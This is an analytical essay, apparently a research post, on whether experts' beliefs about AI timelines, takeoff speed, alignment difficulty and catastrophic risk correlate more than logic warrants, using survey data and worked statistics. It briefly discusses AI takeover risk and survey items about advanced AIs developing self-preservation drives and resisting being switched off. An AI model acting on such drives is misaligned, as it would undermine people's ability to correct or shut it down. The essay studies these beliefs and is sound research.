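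These arguments show that a slow takeoff could still end in disaster, but they don't rule out that speed makes a difference unless one is nearly certain that governments and companies would do nothing useful with several more years. For some people, then, takeoff speed matters only because of what they believe institutions would do with the extra time.

### Alignment difficulty and risk

Harder alignment should mean higher risk, and this is the closest of the links to a matter of definition. The part of P(doom) that comes from misaligned AI is a product:

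risk = P(AGI arrives) × P(it is misaligned, if it arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it is misaligned)

The second number, the chance of misalignment, affects the risk more when the third, the chance that misalignment leads to disaster, is high. Another reader of Heninger's essay put the third number above 90%. If it is exactly 90% and AGI is certain to arrive, raising the chance of misalignment from 20% to 80% raises the risk of disaster from 18% to 72%. Someone who trusts the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might put the third number at 5%, and the same change would then raise the risk only from 1% to 4%. Both people are reasoning correctly, although only the first should care much about how hard alignment is.

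The best argument for a weak link between believing alignment is hard and having a high P(doom) is that P(doom) also depends on other things. Limits on what AI can access might prevent a catastrophe even if alignment fails, and a person who mainly fears that a small group will use AI to seize power can think alignment is easy and still have a high P(doom). But I expect a strong correlation among people who think mostly about AI takeover.

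### Alignment difficulty and institutions

A strong correlation would be hardest to justify between beliefs about how difficult alignment is and beliefs about how competent governments are. The difficulty of alignment is a fact about AI and mathematics, and nothing about how neural networks learn makes the people who regulate them slow.

Some beliefs about AI risk are logically linked, but the links depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Whether governments are competent has little to do with how hard alignment is, but whether they will do enough to prevent a catastrophe depends on it a good deal, since a harder problem demands more of them. Similarly, distrust of institutions is a reason to doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time, but not a reason to think the problem itself is harder. Survey questions that mix the difficulty of the problem with how well institutions will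 respond will produce a higher correlation, and part of it will be warranted.

Alignment difficulty and government inaction could even be negatively correlated. If alignment is obviously hard, AI systems will misbehave early and often, which will give governments the evidence and public support to act. Governments may have neither if alignment looks easy until the last moment.

Rick Korzekwa, a co-author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, tried to work out how much one idea could explain. The idea is that current research leads to AGI by default, and with little warning. He thought this would make a person worried about timelines, takeoff, alignment, the cost of failing on the first attempt, and how hard it is to coordinate. But he couldn't see why it should lead so strongly to four other beliefs that seemed to come with it:

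- "Warning shots", meaning smaller disasters that alert people to the danger, will not improve anyone's behavior at all.
- Someone, somewhere, will pour resources into building AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which does only particular kinds of task, hardly matters strategically.
- The cost of computing power will keep falling on or near its present trend.

Korzekwa noticed that people often claim more than the idea supports. They tend to say that the relevant institutions are incapable of coordinating, rather than that coordination is hard because AGI will arrive suddenly. He thought some of the list could be explained by a broader belief that aligning anything is difficult, whether an AI, an institution or a civilization, but he still found the overall case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said that the four beliefs should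 in theory be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff.

I am less sure about the fourth belief, because cheaper computing is one of the main reasons to expect AGI soon. The belief about warning shots is a much better test, since a sudden takeoff might mean there are no warning shots, but it isn't evidence of how people would react to one.

### Using people's own conditional forecasts

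Arguments like these can more easily show whether a correlation should be positive or negative than how strong it should be. Conditional forecasts, in which someone estimates the probability of one event assuming that another happens, are a better guide to strength. If the same person estimates the risk under slow progress and again under rapid progress, the difference measures how much that person thinks speed matters.

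The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of this kind from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The catastrophe is an AI-related one in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

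The median expert put the chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach that scale, because some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first.

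LEAP's forecasts also link the speed of AI progress to political institutions. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. When rapid progress wasn't assumed, the median forecast was that the top ten economies would include about as many authoritarian states as they do today. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has some reason to be more pessimistic about governments, whatever they think about alignment.

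To turn the risk forecasts into a yardstick, let *q* be a person's probability of rapid progress, and treat slow progress as the only alternative. The overall risk by 2100 is then 10% × q + 2% × (1 − q), which has the form

risk = a + b × q

Here *a* is the risk if progress is slow, and *b* is the extra risk if it is rapid. For the median expert, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.08. Ben might put *q* at 10%, which gives a risk of 2.8%. Ana might put it at 90%, which gives 9.2%. If both accepted the median expert's conditional forecasts, their disagreement about the speed of progress would account for a gap of about 6 percentage points, but the actual gap is about 50.

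Real people differ nearly as much. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 150 times the second, whereas the median LEAP expert's risk estimate was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress.

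### From a slope to a correlation

The number *b* is a slope, and getting from there to a correlation takes one more step. Let *a* vary from person to person, since some people think AI is dangerous even if progress is slow and others don't. If *a* and *q* are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other, the warranted correlation between a person's *q* and their overall risk is

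r = b × SD(q) / SD(risk)

Suppose the SD of *q* is 0.25 and the SD of the risk is 0.24, which is plausible for a group with many answers near zero and a few very high ones. With *b* at 0.08, the correlation is 0.08 × 0.25 / 0.24, or about 0.08. Few surveys are large enough for researchers to distinguish a correlation this small from zero. If the SDs stay the same, the correlation grows in proportion to *b*.

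| Extra risk from rapid progress (*b*) | Risk if *q* is 10% | Risk if *q* is 90% | Warranted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.8% | 9.2% | 0.08 |
| 0.24 | 4.4% | 23.6% | 0.25 |
| 0.48 | 6.8% | 45.2% | 0.50 |

The risk columns hold *a* at 2%. Among the 59 safety leaders, the correlation between timelines and risk had a magnitude of 0.25. Given these spreads, a slope three times the median expert's would be enough to justify a correlation of that size.

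The slope measures how much Ana should lower her estimate of the risk if she stops expecting rapid progress, while the correlation measures how well anyone could guess her estimate from her view of progress. Suppose a second group agrees about nearly everything except the speed of AI, so that the SD of its risk estimates is only 0.03. With the same slope of 0.08, the warranted correlation in that group is 0.67. The correlation is higher than in the first group because members disagree less about other things, not because they think speed matters more. A weak correlation therefore shouldn't reassure a government deciding whether to slow AI down, since the relevant figure for that decision is the fivefold difference in risk.

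The assumption that *a* and *q* are independent matters most. If they have a correlation ρ of their own, the formula becomes

r = [b × SD(q) + ρ × SD(a)] / SD(risk)

With ρ at 0.3 and the SD of *a* at 0.24, the correlation rises from about 0.08 to about 0.37. Some of this increase could be warranted. A person who thinks AGI is easy to build should expect rapid progress by 2030, and should also worry more about the seventy years after a slow start, because AGI could still arrive suddenly. But a general gloominess of the kind Heninger suspects would also raise both answers. So anyone defending a high correlation between speed and risk has to argue either that *b* is much larger than the median expert thinks, or that *a* and *q* go together for a good reason.

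For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what would happen to the economy in each case. Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance in their forecasts of American economic growth for 2030, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, so an SD of 0.25 for *q* is high for a group like this one. With an SD of 0.1, the warranted correlation in the first row of the table would fall to about 0.03.

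I don't think this contradicts Cotra's view that the disagreement about AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines". The scenarios that Karger and colleagues used describe what AI can do by 2030, whereas Cotra uses "timelines" to mean how fast capable AI would transform the physical world. Economists who agree about AI's capabilities can disagree completely about the speed of that transformation, and would then make different forecasts for the same scenario. If Cotra is right, answers to a survey question about that speed should correlate with beliefs about risk much more strongly than answers about the date of AGI.

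The calculation simplifies in several other ways. It leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario. It also uses 0.08, the difference between two medians, but if *b* varies across people independently of *q*, the correlation depends on the average *b*, which a few people with very steep slopes could make much higher. Deaths on this scale are not the same as extinction or permanent loss of control, so the slope for P(doom) could be different. A world with rapid progress might also differ from a slow one in ways unrelated to AI, as Karger and colleagues warn about their own scenarios. Conditional forecasts are also opinions. A person who is gloomy about everything may exaggerate how much rapid progress would add to the danger, and a benchmark based on such answers would allow more correlation than is logically warranted.

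## Measuring how the beliefs correlate in surveys

Researchers can compare a measured correlation with a warranted one only if they ask the same people about several cruxes and report how the answers correlate. Few have done so. Most surveys report only the typical answer to each question, which is compatible with almost any correlation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in AI Digest's forecasting survey, 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040 and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. At least 65% must have held both views, but these figures don't show whether the people who expected human-level AI earliest were also the most worried.

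### Timelines and risk among safety leaders

The survey of 59 safety leaders is an exception. The leaders agreed much more about the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing than about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their dates ran from 2031 to 2036, while the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

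With only 59 people, luck could account for much of the −0.25 correlation between the date and the risk. The usual way to work out how much is to convert *r* into another number,

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

because the sampling error of *z* roughly follows a bell curve with an SD of 1/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of people. Here *z* is −0.255 and its SD is 0.134. Going 1.96 SDs in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval for *r* of about −0.48 to 0.01. The method assumes bell-shaped answers, and the risk estimates have a long tail of high ones, so the interval is approximate.

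That interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Ignoring the sign, it includes both 0.08, the warranted correlation based on the median LEAP expert's forecasts, and 0.37, the figure when people's views on speed and on the danger of slow progress are correlated. A correlation of 0.08 would mean that the safety leaders' beliefs cluster no more tightly than logic warrants, while 0.37 might mean that general pessimism is influencing their beliefs.

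A larger survey could distinguish between these possibilities. To have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation from zero, a survey needs about 3 + (2.8/z)² people, where z is the Fisher transform of the correlation. That is roughly 120 people for a correlation of 0.25 and 1,200 for one of 0.08. Surveying 120 people is realistic even within AI safety, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) had answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Reaching 1,200 would probably require surveying machine-learning researchers in general.

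A weak correlation can still go with a large difference in opinion. The middle half of the AGI dates spans five years, which suggests an SD of about four years, and the SD of the risk estimates was 24 percentage points. A correlation of −0.25 then gives a slope of −0.25 × 24 / 4, or −1.5 points per year. A leader who expected AGI ten years later than a colleague would, on average, have given a risk about 15 points lower. The median LEAP expert put the whole difference in risk between slow and rapid progress at only 8 points. The leaders' larger difference looks excessive, but they think AI is more dangerous in general, and anyone who thinks so has reason to care more about how soon it comes.

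The leaders who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned toward spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward spending less. The organizers gave no coefficient for this link. People who expect AGI later can reasonably leave more of the technical work to future researchers. But the same reasoning could apply to preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, so it isn't obvious why a later date should count against alignment work in particular.

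### Two viewpoints among AI experts

The summit survey measured only one of the links between cruxes. Field's survey covered more beliefs and is the main evidence that AI experts hold distinct packages of beliefs. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 responded (about 10%). Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About a hundred others were doctoral students, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge.

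To find out what skeptics object to, Field transcribed 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. Field then used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

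| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% |
| People can always switch off an AI that misbehaves | 35% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
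| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

These percentages show that many experts hold some beliefs from each camp. Since 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

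Field then calculated the correlations between answers and drew them as a network, linking two items only if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The three skeptical beliefs about tools, overstated risks and switching AIs off form what Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. Belief in emerging drives for self-preservation correlated with the view that researchers should be concerned, and these two form the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective.

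The links are probably real. The nine statements and a question about when to build AGI make 45 pairs, and if none were truly related, we would expect fewer than one pair to exceed 0.25 by chance. But the network includes only the timing question and the five statements with the strongest correlations, so it makes the experts' beliefs look more tightly correlated overall than they are.

It is less clear that there are two viewpoints. Suppose experts differ only in how worried they are, on a smooth scale with most people near the middle. Less worried experts will tend to agree with the three "tool" statements, and more worried experts with the two "agent" statements. The statements in each set will then correlate positively with each other, as they do in the network, even though the experts don't form two separate groups.

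Finding out whether respondents fall into groups requires grouping them by their answers, and Field ran no formal cluster analysis. The spread of the answers can't show whether there are groups either. The SDs for the five statements in the network were between 1.0 and 1.3 points, and an SD slightly above 1 could come from two equal-sized camps answering mostly 2 and 4 or from a single broad peak centered on 3.

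The timing question asks when people *should* build AGI, not when they will, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted it never to be built gave a much lower 1.8. Field found that preferred timing and the perceived seriousness of the risk had one of the strongest correlations in the survey. Logic would lead us to expect this pattern, since people who think AI is easy to control have less reason to wait.

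Treating these preferences as forecasts would give the wrong sign for the relationship between timelines and worry. In Field's data, *wanting* AGI soon goes with being unworried, whereas among the safety leaders, *expecting* it soon goes with being worried. The survey item closest to a forecast is the statement that AGI is too distant to worry about, which Field describes as highly correlated with other beliefs. But this statement combines a date with a judgment about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years and thinks safety work should start now would disagree with it just as firmly as someone who expects AGI in five.

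The statement that some AIs may have morally important welfare fell outside the packages, correlating only minimally with the others. A modest correlation would have been reasonable, because an AI with its own goals seems a better candidate for having welfare than a tool does. At least on this question, experts were not simply answering according to how seriously they take advanced AI in general. There could still be a general factor of doom, since the moral status of AI has little to do with doom.

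None of the nine statements in Field's survey is about whether governments or companies would notice a danger and act in time. So the survey can't show whether the experts' views of institutions correlate with their views of the technology.

### Familiarity with safety research, and a reading experiment

Respondents also rated how well they knew several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The better people knew this term, the less they tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. If all 111 respondents answered both questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

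Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The correlation is too weak to support that as the main explanation. Knowing the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. Worry may also lead people to learn the vocabulary, and the sample included some safety researchers, who are bound to know the terms and usually worry more. Even if learning the arguments changes minds, the correlation can't show whether the arguments are good.

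An experiment in the same survey tested whether reading warnings about AI changed people's views. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings: an essay on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction. Views shifted slightly toward concern, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance, and very different texts had similar effects.

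Field takes this resistance as evidence that robust worldviews exist, but the evidence is weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and groups that small would reveal only large differences between texts. People also have good reason not to abandon a considered opinion after five minutes of reading, whether or not that opinion is tied to their other beliefs.

The design could still be useful in a larger study. If a text changes people's minds about whether AI can be switched off, and their opinion on a logically unrelated question then changes too, something besides logic must connect the two. A correlation alone can't show which belief changed first, or whether either influenced the other.

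### How much the LEAP experts disagree

LEAP is bigger, and its members make forecasts instead of saying whether they agree with statements. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys are monthly. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three, partly because they also wrote explanations of their forecasts.

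On many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. This makes it possible to separate how unsure each person is from how much people disagree:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

Suppose one panelist expects AI to assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, another expects 20%, and each forecast has an SD of 5 points. Variance is the SD squared, so each forecast has a variance of 25. The two expected values are each 5 points from their average of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. The total variance is 50, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement.

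The real split was almost the same. Across all the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. Experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter of them thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter thought the share would be under 10%. Differences among the four professions were small.

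This split treats each question separately, so it doesn't measure clustering. Experts could disagree just as much on every question whether or not the same people were always on the same side. The split does affect how far apart the camps are, because sorting people by their best guesses hides their doubt. When half of the variation is the forecasters' own doubt, two experts with different best guesses may each think the other's is quite possible.

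LEAP has since collected most of what a proper test would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's fourth-wave forecasts of how AI would affect AI research, which bears on takeoff. The ninth wave covered catastrophe and authoritarian government. In the eighth, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than a strong professional, at no more than five times the cost.

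The safety leaders' median of 2033 is 17 years earlier than the 2050 date, even though their definition of AGI included much physical work. The LEAP experts' expectations also varied more, so their answers would be a better place to look for a correlation.

Another kind of test is possible when panelists answer the same question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. With two questions repeated this way, one could check whether the people who raised their answer to the first also raised their answer to the second. A fixed tendency to be gloomy or cheerful would affect a person's old and new answers equally, so it could not explain a correlation between the changes.

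The Forecasting Research Institute plans to analyze "schools of thought" among the experts, but it does not seem to have published the results yet.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

Karger and colleagues extended the LEAP kind of calculation by asking what the disagreement is about. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they presented their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI to 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

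Their appendix illustrates the method with two invented forecasters who predict American economic growth. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens, and 2.4% otherwise. Each is also somewhat uncertain about the growth rate within each scenario.

We can isolate their disagreement about the speed of AI by giving both forecasters the same growth rates, the pair's weighted averages of 7.6% for rapid progress and about 2.2% otherwise, while letting each keep their own probabilities. A's overall forecast is then 4.4% and B's is 2.8%, and this gap accounts for 11% of the total variance. Their disagreement about the effects of AI is the difference between their growth forecasts within each scenario, which accounts for 3%. The rest is the forecasters' own uncertainty.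 The real economists looked very different from A and B.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's doubt about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Each person's doubt about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |

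The pattern was similar for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050. Disagreement within a scenario accounted for 39.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts, and disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounted for 0.2%. Among the AI experts, the figures were 61.7% and 0.7%.

Karger and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Their own result depends heavily on how much people expect AI to affect growth. The median economist forecast annual growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Someone with those views who became 10 percentage points more confident of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Economists could therefore disagree a great deal about the speed of AI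 progress and still forecast similar growth. Among people who expect explosive growth, the same disagreement would change the forecasts far more.

The scenarios also bundle many abilities, so two people may picture different things when they read "rapid progress", and the calculation would count this as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think these differences mattered little, because most respondents who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. They accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the industry.

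The same data allow a rough check for packages of beliefs. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average chance expected growth of 3.3% if it happened, and the others expected 3.5%. This is some evidence that the first group is not a camp excited or alarmed about AI in general, because such a camp should also expect rapid progress to have bigger effects. Among the AI experts, those who gave the rapid scenario an above-average chance did expect slightly higher growth, 4.0% against 3.6%, but there were only around two dozen people in each group.

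Beliefs about growth and employment did correlate. Economists who forecast growth of at least 5% under rapid progress expected 46.6% of adults to be in the labor force by 2050 in that scenario, while the other economists expected 58%. The gap was wider among superforecasters, at 30% against 59%, though only 32 of them answered both questions. This link makes sense, because AI that can replace most workers would raise output and reduce employment. By contrast, the economists' beliefs hardly correlated where no economic mechanism obviously connects them.

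### Spot checks among machine-learning researchers

Heninger made a quick attempt to test his suspicion with three pairs of questions from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The survey's milestone is "human-level AI", which is close to what others call AGI.

- The year by which human-level AI has an even chance of existing, and the probability that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after it arrives.
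- The probability of human-level AI within 20 years, and the probability that AI vastly smarter than people would follow within two years of it.
- The probability of human-level AI within ten years, and the probability that humanity loses control of it and goes extinct.

The first two pairs compare timelines with takeoff, and the third compares timelines with risk. Heninger reported that none of the pairs looked correlated. He gave no coefficients, and a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is very hard to see in a scatter plot. His check is evidence against strong correlations between these beliefs among these researchers, but it can't rule out correlations as weak as those logic warrants.

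Heninger wasn't sure how to interpret the result. Researchers whose answers don't correlate may have thought carefully about each question, or may not have thought about any of them. He also doubted that these were the right people to test his idea on, because he had suspected a general factor among AI *safety* researchers. His only evidence for a correlation was an informal graph of answers to two doom-related questions, which showed some correlation and bunching at the extremes. The graph came with a warning that it was "wildly out-of-date", and he put little weight on it.

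The next survey in the series would allow a much better test. It covered 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the median estimate gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If most of the 1,321 people who answered the question about extinction also gave dates, the margin of error on the correlation between the two answers would be about 0.05, small enough to detect a true correlation of 0.08. AI Impacts reanalyzed the 2023 answers and released its code in December 2024, then published an explanation of its methods in October 2025, but it does not seem to have published correlations between the cruxes.

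Surveys of safety researchers are older and much smaller. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists two. One went to about 117 people at organizations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. It asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was to be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. These questions overlap so much that even a very high correlation between the answers would not be evidence that beliefs cluster more tightly than logic warrants. The other survey had 75 respondents and asked which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely.

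### What factor and cluster analyses could add

Correlations between pairs of questions are only a first step toward testing for a general factor. Factor analysis looks at all the pairs at once and estimates how far a few hidden scales could account for them. In the simplest case, *k* questions all correlate with one another at the same positive *r*, and the leading scale accounts for this share of the total variation:

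share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

For the nine questions on Heninger's list, the share would be 11% if the answers were unrelated, 33% if every pair correlated at 0.25, and 56% if every pair correlated at 0.5. Logical links between the questions also raise the share, so a high share would not prove that people answer from a general feeling of doom. Correlations between logically unrelated questions would be better evidence of that.

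Cluster analysis groups people instead of questions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies one version, called latent class analysis, to a national sample of Americans. The method assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that within a group, knowing one answer doesn't help to predict another. It then looks for the groups that best reproduce the pattern of answers. The best solution had four:

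| Group | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% |

These groups don't fall neatly along a line from calm to alarmed. The Extreme Alarm group was the most concerned about AI and trusted it least, but the Moderate Skeptics were more negative about AI driving. The public's opinions may be structured differently from those of specialists, who have usually spent much longer on the arguments. Nobody seems to have published a factor or cluster analysis of AI researchers' beliefs.

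### Measured and warranted correlations compared

The table collects the links from all these surveys. Worried answers count as high except in rows that describe the beliefs in other terms, so the safety leaders' −0.25 appears as 0.25. The warranted column gives a number only where the earlier calculations produced one, and those numbers depend on rough assumptions.

Only the first row allows a numerical comparison, and the warranted value falls within its uncertainty range. There is no measurement for the pair that would be most revealing, alignment difficulty and the competence of institutions. The surveys so far therefore show that some beliefs about AI correlate, but not that they correlate more strongly than logic warrants.

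| Beliefs compared | Who answered | Measured link | Warranted link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI and high risk | 59 safety leaders | 0.25 (interval −0.01 to 0.48) | About 0.08 from the median LEAP expert's forecasts; more if speed matters more |
| Early AGI and high risk | Machine-learning researchers, checked by Heninger | None visible | As above |
| Early AGI and fast takeoff | Machine-learning researchers, checked by Heninger | None visible | Probably positive; 0.28 in the illustrative model |
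| Early AGI and more spending on misaligned AI | 59 safety leaders | Positive, no coefficient | Weakly positive |
| AIs as tools, risks overstated, and AIs easy to switch off | 111 experts, surveyed by Field | Positive; at least 0.25 for each line in the network | Positive, size unknown |
| AIs seeking self-preservation, and researchers needing to be concerned | 111 experts, surveyed by Field | At least 0.25 | Positive, size unknown |
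| Wanting AGI soon, and thinking AIs are easy to switch off | 111 experts, surveyed by Field | Strongly positive | Strongly positive |
| Knowing "instrumental convergence", and thinking risks overstated | 111 experts, surveyed by Field | −0.23 | Depends on how good the arguments are |
| AI welfare and the other eight statements | 111 experts, surveyed by Field | Minimal | Weak |
| Rapid progress being likely, and its raising growth a lot | Economists, surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Little or none | None needed |
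| High growth and low employment under rapid progress | Economists, surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Positive, no coefficient | Positive |
| Fast takeoff and high risk | Nobody | Not measured | Positive, probably the clearest causal link |
| Hard alignment and high risk | Nobody directly | Not measured | Strong among people who mainly fear AI takeover |
| Hard alignment and incompetent institutions | Nobody | Not measured | Near zero |

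## Ruling out errors of measurement

The correlation of 0.25 among the safety leaders is between their survey answers, which are only rough evidence of their beliefs. Flaws in a survey can make unrelated beliefs look correlated or hide a correlation that exists. Several of these flaws can shift a correlation by as much as the difference between 0.08 and 0.25.

### Flaws that make beliefs look packaged

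The simplest flaw is asking about the same belief twice, which can make one belief look like two linked ones. Field asked experts whether people overstate catastrophic risks, and also whether technical researchers should be concerned about them. Someone can agree with both, but both answers depend heavily on how serious that person thinks the risks are. If that opinion accounts for 40% of the variation in each answer and nothing else links them, they will correlate at −0.4, well beyond the strength of 0.25 that Field required for a line in the network.

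Repeated questions also exaggerate the evidence for a general factor. In a survey of five unrelated beliefs, the leading factor accounts for 20% of the variation. If one of the five questions restates another, and the two correlate at 0.6, the share rises to 32%.

Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit known as acquiescence. If it accounts for 15% of the variation in every answer, it adds 0.15 to the correlation between any two statements. Field included statements both for and against safety concerns, which helps. But all three statements in the "tool" viewpoint express skepticism and both in the "agent" viewpoint express concern, so acquiescence would still raise the correlations within each viewpoint.

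Researchers can measure acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, by reversing one statement for a random half of the respondents. Suppose two statements correlate at 0.35 in their original form and at −0.15 after the reversal. The reversal changes the sign of the real link but not the effect of the habit, so the habit contributes (0.35 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.10 and the real link is (0.35 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.25.

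Testing many pairs of answers also produces false correlations. With 111 respondents, any correlation stronger than about 0.19 is statistically significant at the 5% level, and one in twenty unrelated pairs will pass that test by chance. Field asked about nine beliefs, eight technical terms and the preferred timing of AGI, which makes 153 pairs. Even if no pair were related, seven or eight would look significant.

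The belief network's higher threshold makes it fairly safe from this problem. The correlation of −0.23 between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated is less safe, because the four safety terms and three "tool" statements make 12 pairs, and a strict correction for 12 tests would require a correlation of about 0.27. Showing only the strongest links also exaggerates them. If the true correlation were 0.20, the measured correlation would reach 0.25 in about three out of ten surveys of this size, and would average about 0.31 in those surveys.

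Pooling different groups can produce a correlation that exists in none of them. Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's sample. On the five-point scale, they gave an average of 1.57 to the claim that the risks are overstated and 1.29 to the claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The academics' averages were 3.27 and 2.93. Even if the two answers were unrelated within every profession, combining the professions would link them, because the safety researchers are low on both. The size of the effect is

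r = p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ / (SD₁ × SD₂)

Here *p* is the share of safety researchers, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the gaps between them and everyone else. Field's figures give 0.093 × 0.907 × 1.72 × 1.62 / (1.19 × 1.32), or about 0.15, which comes from roughly ten people. If a sample were split evenly between safety researchers and academics, and answers within each group had an SD of 1.1 points, the same gaps would produce a correlation of about 0.37.

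The gap between the professions is real and needs an explanation. But only the correlation within each profession can show whether, for example, academics who doubt that an off switch would work are more likely than other academics to take catastrophe seriously.

### Flaws that hide a real link

People who answer the same question twice often give different answers. "Reliability" is the share of the variation in answers that reflects stable differences between people. The remainder is noise, which makes each set of answers more spread out without connecting them, so the observed correlation is too small. This shrinkage is called attenuation, and the usual correction is

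true r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If both reliabilities are 0.6, an observed 0.25 implies a true correlation of 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42.

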